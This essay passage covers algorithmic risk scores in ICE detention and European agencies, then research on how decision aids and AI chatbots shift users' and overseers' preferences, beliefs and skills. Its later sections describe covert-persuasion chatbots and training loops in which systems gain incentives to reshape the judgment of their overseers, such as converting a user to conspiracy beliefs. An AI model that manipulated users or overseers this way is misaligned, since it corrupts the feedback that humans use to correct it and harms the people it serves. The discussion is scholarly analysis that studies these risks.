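In February 2015, ICE removed bond from the recommendations and rebuilt the flight risk score around the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without permission after January 1, 2014, added 14 points, and nine were enough for the high category. A recent arrival may be a priority for deportation without being likely to flee, so the change put a policy preference into a number that supervisors would read as a prediction.

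Evans and Koulish see a similar problem in how the tool treated drunk driving. A charge added seven points when the tool was used to decide on detention, but counted as a minor offense when it was used to choose the security level of the jail. They argue that a true measure of danger would not vary between the two decisions. Their argument is weaker here, because someone who is dangerous behind the wheel may not be dangerous in jail.

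### The removal of release in 2017

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, so the tool could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. It then left the decision to a supervisor two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. ICE said the change would align its process with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration, according to Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018).

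In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used the sudden software update to estimate the software's effect on decisions. The people ICE arrests usually differ little from one week to the next, so the update probably caused any abrupt change in decisions that day. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Human review did little to offset the change. Before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Afterward, they rejected detention recommendations slightly more often, but supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who had ordered a release, which canceled some of the effect of those rejections.

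Trump had signed the executive order more than four months earlier, so a response to the order alone would probably have started before June 5. The software therefore probably had an effect of its own, but the method can't separate that effect from the effect of any instructions that ICE gave its staff on the same day. Hausman also could not tell how much of the fall came from changes to the flight risk scores and how much from changes to the recommendations.

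A rough calculation suggests that the missing release recommendation was only part of the cause. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), an analysis for a lawsuit against ICE, shows that the tool had recommended release in about 5% of New York cases. If the national share was similar and officers rejected more than half of these recommendations, losing them would explain less than 2.5 percentage points of the five-point fall. The cut in referrals to supervisors may explain much of the rest.

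The tool and the policy are compatible explanations for the national result. ICE's leaders wanted more detention, and changing the software was one way to get it. A written order to officers might have worked just as well, but the study doesn't test this. An order openly states a policy, whereas people outside the agency may not notice a software change. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes transparently.

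### What New York's records show

The New York office's records make it possible to see how staff treated people whom the tool rated as low risk on both scores.

| Year | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 58% |
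| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 97% |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 62 | 96% |

In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, all by June 5. ICE released or set bond for only 36 low-risk people that whole year, so staff rejected at least 112 of the recommendations, or about three-quarters. In 2014, the tool had recommended release for 234 people, and staff had released or set bond for 215 low-risk people. New York's practice had evidently become much harsher while the tool could still recommend release.

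The figures for 2018 support the same conclusion. The tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to supervisors, who were free to choose release. ICE detained at least 139 of those 144 without bond. The software may still have made detention easier, because a supervisor no longer had to write a reason for detaining someone with low scores. But it cannot have been the main cause of these detentions, because it left the decision to the supervisors.

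The removal of bond in 2015 is harder to interpret. Among all New York cases, the share of people detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. But the number of cases also fell by half, and the government had just changed its priorities for whom to arrest, so the people in the 2015 records may have been quite different from those in 2014.

In 2020, two detained men sued ICE's New York office, claiming that it had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied this, saying that officers considered each person individually, that the tool was leaving more decisions to supervisors, and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that none of this explained why detention had risen so steeply. He found that the men were likely to prove the policy existed, and temporarily barred the office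 from using stricter practices than it had used before June 6, 2017.

In December 2020, after the order, the men's lawyers at the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, told the court that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool (NYCLU, 2020). The two sides settled in 2022. Lawyers later reported that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person and offered no one bond (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*, 2025). They went back to court, and a judge ordered ICE to comply (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*). Restoring the release recommendation alone would probably not change much at an office this determined to detain people.

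### Unemployment offices in Poland and Austria, and police in Spain

European agencies have used similar categories to distribute help and protection.

| | Poland | Austria | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | Unemployed people | Job seekers | Women who report violence by a partner or former partner |
| Categories | Three profiles | High, middle and low chance of work | Originally five levels, up to extreme risk |
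| What the category determined | Which job services a person could get | Priority for training and other support | The minimum police protection |
| How often staff departed from it | Under 1% of cases | No reliable figure | About 5% of cases |
| What happened to it | Ended in 2019 | Blocked in 2020 before full use | New version in 2025 |

Poland introduced its profiles in 2014. A clerk asked 24 questions, and the software assigned a profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, had access to only a narrow set of programs. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of the assignments. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, listed lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the software's objectivity as reasons clerks changed so few. Clerks may have disagreed with more assignments than they changed, since a clerk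 who wanted another profile could record an answer differently, which would not count as a change. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out which data to use in a ministerial regulation instead of a law passed by parliament.

Austria's employment service planned to use a model to sort job seekers into three groups and concentrate its support on the middle one. The high group had at least a 66% predicted chance of working for 90 days within seven months. The low group had less than a 25% predicted chance of working for 180 days within two years, and the service planned to send them to cheaper outside counseling. Someone with a 24% chance on the two-year prediction would therefore get a different kind of help from someone with a 26% chance, although the model was hardly precise enough to distinguish them. The country's data protection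 authority blocked the system in August 2020, and the dispute moved to the courts.

The Spanish system, VioGén, dates from 2007. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level sets the protection they must provide, from occasional contact to a round-the-clock guard. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a research group in Barcelona, officers left it unchanged about 95% of the time.

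The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women, and that the system had rated 55 of the victims as being at negligible or low risk. A woman with a low rating could therefore be in great danger and have little protection. The ratings may still have been informative, because most women in the system had low ratings. If 90% of women are in the lower categories and 56% of the killings occur there, a woman in the higher categories is about seven times as likely to be killed. But most of the deaths would still occur in the lower categories, so the minimum protection those women receive matters a great deal. The 2025 version removed the lowest category.

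### When producing a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks scores that show how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman credit, she demanded information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Who made the decision mattered because European data protection law generally bans fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

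The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Otherwise, there might be no one to hold responsible, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

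The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The law allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if national law permits them with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union left the German court to decide whether Germany's data protection act meets this last condition.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to the job seekers' algorithm. Having an adviser make the final decision did not settle the matter, so the court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how much the groups would determine advisers' decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the European court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula does not meet this requirement.

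As with the judge in Dane County, frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that a bank relies on it. A better test is to compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off, who are otherwise nearly identical. If a bank lends to 80% of those just above it and 10% of those just below, its decisions depend largely on the score.

### Reasons to bind officials to a score

The best argument for letting scores determine which measures are available is that officials treat similar people differently when left to decide for themselves. Some ICE offices automatically detained people arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) describes the hope that risk assessment would make decisions more uniform and reduce unnecessary detention. ICE undermined this by letting offices keep their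 local policies. If the assessment's release recommendations had been binding, many of the low-risk people whom officers chose to detain would have been released.

Voluntary use of risk scores can also fade. A risk assessment policy in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*). A binding rule might have preserved the reduction, but it would also have prevented judges from correcting the tool's mistakes.

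Categories can also help an agency ration services. Suppose an employment office has 100 training places, and training affects the three groups as follows.

| Chance of work | Without training | With training | Extra jobs from 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High group | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| Middle group | 45% | 60% | 15 |
| Low group | 10% | 13% | 3 |

Austria's model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from training. If training raised the low group's chance of finding work from 10% to 35%, 100 places for that group would produce 25 extra jobs. If the same places would produce fewer extra jobs in the middle group, reserving them for that group would be a mistake, even if every score was accurate.

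A binding link can also protect people from a careless or hostile official. Spanish officers can't lower a woman's risk level, so an officer who doesn't take her seriously still has to provide the minimum protection. An officer who sees a danger that the questionnaire missed can provide more. ICE could have used a similar rule to protect liberty, by letting officers release people the tool recommended detaining but not detain those it recommended releasing.

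Published rules also let people check how an agency reached its decision. A person who knows that two traffic convictions are worth four points can point out that one of them belongs to somebody else. An officer's general impression is much harder to challenge. ICE prevented such checks by withholding its tool's results from detained people, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention.

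## Whether people come to prefer what the system offers

A rule that ties measures to a score limits officials' choices. A decision aid might also change what officials prefer, so that they would choose from the options it offers even if no rule required it.

Suppose a caseworker at the housing office used to phone the finance team to arrange repayment plans. After a year of using software that has no button for repayment plans, she nearly always sends warnings instead. She may have learned that the plans work less well than she thought (a new belief), or she may care less about keeping tenants in their homes (a new preference). Warnings may have become easier to send (saved effort), or repayment plans may no longer occur to her (lost skill at finding alternatives).

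A simple model separates the four. The caseworker picks the option $x$ in her consideration set $C$ that maximizes

$$p(x)\,u - e(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is her estimate of the chance that the option saves the tenancy, $u$ is how much she values saving it, and $e(x)$ is the effort involved. At first, she thinks a repayment plan works 80% of the time and a warning 60%. Saving a tenancy is worth 10 to her, a plan takes 3 units of effort, and a warning takes 2. Any one of the four changes is enough to make her switch to warnings.

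| What changes | Plan | Warning | How to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | |
| Belief: she thinks plans work 65% of the time | 3.5 | 4 | Ask for her estimates, then show her reliable figures |
| Preference: a saved tenancy is worth only 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Ask how much lost rent she would accept to save a home |
| Effort: warnings now take none | 5 | 6 | Make plans equally easy to arrange |
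| Skill: plans don't occur to her | Not considered | 4 | Turn off the software and ask her to list every option |

Researchers usually need more than one test. If plans become as easy as warnings, the caseworker will return to plans whether her effort or her preference had changed, so researchers need to ask the question about lost rent too. They also need her answers from before the software arrived, or answers from similar colleagues who don't use it. A caseworker who fears blame for departing from a recommendation can behave the same way without any of these four changes.

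### Liking an option more after choosing it

If approving a proposal makes people like it more, overseers who approve many proposals could gradually come to prefer the kinds of options the system proposes. Since 1956, psychologists have used the free-choice experiment to study whether choosing something makes people like it more. People rate a set of items, such as posters or music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with one's actions. People supposedly reduce this discomfort by lowering their opinion of the rejected item.

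In some experiments, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the chosen item's rating can rise relative to the rejected item's even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and the choice reveals something about a person's preference that the first rating missed.

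For example, suppose a person's true liking is 6 for poster A and 8 for poster B, and each rating comes out one point too high or one point too low, at random. Sometimes the person rates both posters 7. The researcher sees a tie and asks for a choice, and the person picks B. In the second round, the ratings average 6 for A and 8 for B. Researchers measure the "spread" between the items as the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's:

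$$(8 - 7) - (6 - 7) = 2$$

The person appears to have moved the posters two points apart after choosing, but liked them exactly as much as before.

Comparing these people with a group that rates twice and never chooses doesn't solve the problem, because researchers often dropped participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total, but couldn't drop their equivalents from a group that made no choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though a version of it can be recovered. The practical problem remains. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and still got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including a larger spread after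 difficult choices.

In one corrected design, some participants rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, so researchers can subtract this group's spread from that of people who chose after the first rating and before the second. Chen and Risen found no effect of choosing in their first experiment of this kind. In their second, they made the choice more important and found an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

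In another design, people make a choice that can't reveal their preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between two vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had picked, but not when a computer had made the choice. If this result holds in offices, overseers would be more likely to come to like an option they picked from a menu than one the software assigned.

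The corrected effect is real but smaller than the original one.

| Analysis | Studies | Average effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, traditional design | 18 | 0.61 |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected designs | 4 | 0.26 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected designs | 43 | 0.40 |

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) gives the best available estimate of how much choosing an option changes people's preferences. It combined results from 2,191 people and found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. Johansson and colleagues (2013) found further support by asking people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then giving them the one they had rejected as though they had picked it. People later chose these rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive.

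It is less clear how long such changes last. One study followed people for three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt its conclusion because the comparison group made its choices three years later than the main group. Small changes could also build up. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people made many choices from a limited set of foods. The best predictions of their later choices came from assuming that each decision raised the value of the chosen food and lowered the value of the rejected one.

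In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) propose that choosing can change preferences by bringing new attributes to mind, rather than through discomfort. A person may rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally because both taste good. When forced to choose, the person also thinks about health and picks the orange. Health is still on the person's mind when they rate the two again, so the orange scores higher. A decision aid that compares aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel might similarly teach operators to give those measures more weight, even when they later plan without the aid.

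### Giving up on what is out of reach

Free-choice experiments study options people could have had, while the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines what happens to desires for things people can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. Elster uses the term adaptive preference formation for this process of adjusting what one wants to what is possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, the process is an unconscious reaction to the dissonance people feel when they can't satisfy a desire.

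Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticize the idea that a good policy is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't get them, yet by that standard he loses nothing if somebody keeps him away from them. The same objection applies when an office asks caseworkers whether their software offers every option they want. They may say yes because the options are complete, or because they have stopped wanting the missing ones.

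The fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes without forming any opinion about their flavor, no fact would change his mind. Similarly, evidence could correct a caseworker who wrongly decides that boiler repairs never prevent evictions, but not one who no longer cares about the boilers.

It can be sensible for people to adjust what they want to what is available. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that this adjustment undermines their autonomy when it works through covert influence, meaning a cause that they are necessarily unaware of. Colburn contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape what they want. A caseworker who decides to focus on debt advice because she knows the repair budget is empty is doing character planning. That would not be true if she came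 to prefer debt advice without deciding to, because repairs never appeared among the software's suggestions.

Restoring the missing option can help test whether people's preferences have adapted to its absence. If the housing office adds a button for repayment plans and the caseworker uses it as often as she once arranged them by phone, she probably never stopped wanting them. If she ignores it, her preference may have adapted, or she may have learned that plans don't work. The AI experiments below don't test for this kind of adaptation, because they expose people to what a system offers instead of removing an option.

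### Turning to AI for emotional support

Research on emotional support from chatbots provides some of the best evidence on whether using AI changes whom people want to turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked online volunteers whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each volunteer to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterward, participants chose a partner for a future conversation.

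| Conversation partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues emphasize the gap of about 25 percentage points between the groups afterward. But in their counts of people's first choices, AI's share rose by only 2.4 points in the AI group and fell by 16.7 points among people who had talked to a stranger. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from good experiences with people. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so they can't show how much each kind of conversation contributed.

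Their longer trial, run with OpenAI, is more informative about AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about a randomly assigned kind of topic. Before and after the trial, participants indicated whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
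|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who spent a month discussing non-personal topics with the software barely changed, so practice alone had little effect. The conversations had to involve the kind of help covered by the final question.

New beliefs about the chatbot could explain much of the change. After five minutes with it, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human rated it as highly as those who had chosen AI had expected to. This looks like someone planning to return to a restaurant because they tried it and liked it, though their taste in food may not have changed.

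The trial also has weaknesses. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or failed to meet its requirements, and people who disliked talking to a chatbot every day may have been more likely to leave. In their final answers, participants said whom they would choose, but nobody checked whom they turned to afterward.

### Agreeing with an AI about right and wrong

A shift in an overseer's moral judgment would be more worrying than a shift in taste. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested for shifts in moral judgment with 165 people in Russia and 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The study adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers.

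Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard an answer from an "AI", with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The "AI" was a researcher secretly playing recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the "AI" gave answers that most people would reject. Participants answered aloud and also wrote an answer on a private form.

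The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from those the actors or the AI gave, so a lower number means more agreement. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human group. The last two did not differ significantly, but each group had only about 40 people, too few to establish that an AI with reasons influences people as much as a human majority does.

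In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the ones people wrote in private, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have agreed with the actors out loud to avoid standing out, whereas those who agreed with the AI mostly did so in private too. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning changed people's moral judgments.

That may be true for the length of the session. But participants filled in the forms during the experiment, and nobody tested them again days later or with new dilemmas. They may also have changed their beliefs, either by accepting the AI's reasons as new information or by assuming, as some told the interviewers, that it knew more about ethics than they did. Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much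 it had influenced them.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI system can also influence people by helping them put their views into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, and a survey afterward found that their own views shifted in the same direction.

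*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Participants' views again moved toward the position in the assistant's suggestions, and most did not notice its bias. Views moved more than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so new arguments alone can't explain the shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce it.

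These experiments are relevant to overseers who use software to draft the reasons for their decisions. An officer who accepts a suggested justification for detention may come to believe it more firmly. But the experiments lasted a single session, and the topics were public issues on which many participants probably had no settled view.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Months of exposure to a biased assistant do not necessarily move people's views much further than brief exposure does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

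| | Change in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The study by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that everyday use of an AI system is enough to slowly reshape people's opinions. They argue that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

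People rarely discuss one particular economic policy with a chatbot, but a caseworker using a decision aid sees the same three buttons in every case. In the writing experiments, everyone had to write about the chosen topic, which may be why covert influence worked there within minutes. The eight-week result for the covert chatbot is therefore more reassuring about general-purpose chatbots than about software that staff must consult for each decision.

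Results also conflict on whether a chatbot influences people when nobody has told it to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary informational conversations had no meaningful effect, whereas models instructed to argue for one side changed people's views. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, spoken conversations shifted opinions even without such instructions.

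The effects of open persuasion can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Open persuasion seems to work largely by changing beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that provided facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, and this effect was not detectably weaker than when the AI was trying to persuade. Overseers should change their minds when they get accurate new information, so this kind of shift may be a sign that a decision aid is working as intended.

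### Skill after regular use

The best-known clinical study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined colonoscopies, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study covered four centers in Poland that began using such software in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced the software.

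| | Colonoscopies without AI | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the software arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, because doctors can remove adenomas before they turn into cancer.

The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the whole drop. The patients seen before and after its introduction were different people, and the centers did more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully without it because they had grown used to letting it search. A detection rate that recovered as soon as somebody asked them to take extra care would suggest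 they had been making less effort, while one that took weeks of practice to recover would suggest they had lost skill.

Spotting a growth is also different from thinking of an option that nobody has listed. The housing office could run a closer test by giving caseworkers new cases with the software turned off and counting the workable remedies they name. It could then compare caseworkers who had used the software for a year with similar colleagues who had never used it. If the software users named fewer remedies but recognized good ones as soon as somebody mentioned them, they would have lost skill at finding alternatives but kept their preferences.

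### Trained overseers are mostly missing from this research

Apart from the Polish doctors, the participants in these studies were mostly consumers, online volunteers and other members of the public. They rated posters and snacks, discussed their own feelings, responded to hypothetical dilemmas or gave opinions on politics. None of them had to explain their decisions to a supervisor or had professional training in making them.

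These differences could make professionals either more or less susceptible. A judge has firm views about liberty, legal rules to follow and colleagues who may disagree, and so should be harder to influence than somebody choosing between two posters. But a judge may see the same kind of recommendation several times a day for years, far more exposure than any of these experiments involved.

None of the studies above followed trained overseers over time to see whether a decision aid changed what they wanted. The colonoscopy study came closest, but it covered only six months and measured detection rather than preferences. Court records cover longer periods. In Virginia and Texas the influence of risk scores seemed to fade, but the records don't show whether the judges' priorities had changed.

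An agency that introduces a decision aid in some offices before others could fill this gap. It could choose the first offices at random and give staff in every office the same test cases, with the software turned off, before the launch and every few months afterward. Staff would list the options they could think of, estimate how well each would work, and say what they would give up to get a better result for the person concerned. Comparing early and late offices would show whether staff's skill, beliefs or preferences had changed. If staff chose differently only when the software was on, the more likely explanation would be that they wanted to save effort or feared blame.

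## Training a system on the approval of people it has influenced

If a decision aid changes what its overseers choose, it also changes the record of their choices, which developers may use to train the next version. This creates a loop in which the system shows some options, the overseer approves one, and the approval makes the system more likely to show that option again.

### A loop with four options

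Suppose the housing office's software can propose four remedies for tenants in arrears. A caseworker who knew the facts would, by their own aims, score A at 5, B at 6, C at 9 and D at 4. The software always shows the two remedies with the most past approvals, which at the start are A and B. The caseworker approves B as the better of the two. After 100 similar cases, B has 100 more approvals and C still has none, because the caseworker has never seen it. Each decision was worth 3 points less than choosing C would have been.

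The fault here is missing data, which the software could collect by occasionally showing other remedies. Suppose that in one case out of ten it replaces A with either C or D, chosen at random. C then appears about five times in 100 cases, and the caseworker approves it each time. If A started with 20 approvals, C's five are too few to displace it from the regular menu under a rule that counts total approvals, but a rule that counts approvals per showing would promote C.

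Now suppose that each showing also adds 0.5 to a remedy's felt value, meaning how good it seems to the caseworker.

| Times A and B have appeared | A feels worth | B feels worth | C feels worth | Choice if C appears beside B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | C |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | C |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | B |

After eight rounds, the caseworker rejects C even when the software shows it. Random display now works only if C appears early. If the software has a 5% chance of showing C in each case, the probability that C appears in the first six cases, before B catches up with C, is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. Showing C later would make matters worse, because the log would record that the caseworker saw C and rejected it, and a developer would reasonably read this as evidence that B is better.

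In this version, the software has changed the caseworker's judgment, and more data of the same kind can't correct that. If the software showed C three times without B, C would feel worth 10.5 and the caseworker would prefer it. But 13 showings would do the same for D, the worst remedy. Approval after repeated exposure therefore doesn't show which remedy serves the caseworker's original aims.

The half-point is invented, and nobody has shown that trained overseers' preferences shift so steadily. Data can be missing even without such a shift, and this is more likely when a language model generates the list of options, because its output tends toward typical options even before anyone has approved anything.

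### How selection can reward influence

The software in this example has no incentive to change the caseworker. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system does have such an incentive and when it acts on it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

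Developers often try to keep a system from exploiting this second route by training it to maximize only its immediate reward. To test whether this works, Krueger and colleagues had learning programs play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each program played against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
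| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point, so always defecting averages −0.5 per round and always cooperating averages 0. Cooperating means accepting a worse result now to create a better situation later, much as a recommender might show unpopular articles until its readers come to like them. A program that maximizes only its current score should defect, and programs with ordinary training did.

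The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Programs that happened to cooperate ended up in better situations, scored higher and so were copied. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common algorithm, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

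In a simulated news service, the same selection made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that selection can exploit such an effect, but it does not show how strong the effect is in real readers.

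They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each program to a different copy of the environment, so that any influence it has had benefits another program. This mostly restored the intended behavior in the simple games but didn't work well in the news simulation.

Offices could select systems this way without realizing it. If a housing agency tries ten versions of its software for six months and keeps the one with the highest approval rate, it may pick the version that best fits its caseworkers' aims or the one that has changed the caseworkers most. The latter can happen even if every version optimizes only for the current case.

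### Whose judgment should count

If the judge can change, developers have to decide which version of the judge the system should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Standard models of AI agents use one fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a$ affects both the state of the world $s$ and the state of mind:

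$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

If different states of mind favor different courses of action, the mathematics can't settle which one to satisfy. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total over $n$ rounds of exposure is

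$$-100 + 100(n-1)$$

This is positive from the third round on, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average satisfaction per round would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Any initial loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough rounds.

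Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, even though readers gradually lose trust in it. Planning further ahead would account for that loss, which is one reason YouTube explored it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgment counts, and find a flaw in each. These are the most relevant to a decision aid:

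| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, whose later satisfaction outweighs his first objection |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step, because his objection no longer counts |
| The person on ideal reflection | Somebody has to decide what the person would want, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
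| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on the views they would have reached alone |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | The system often has to do nothing |

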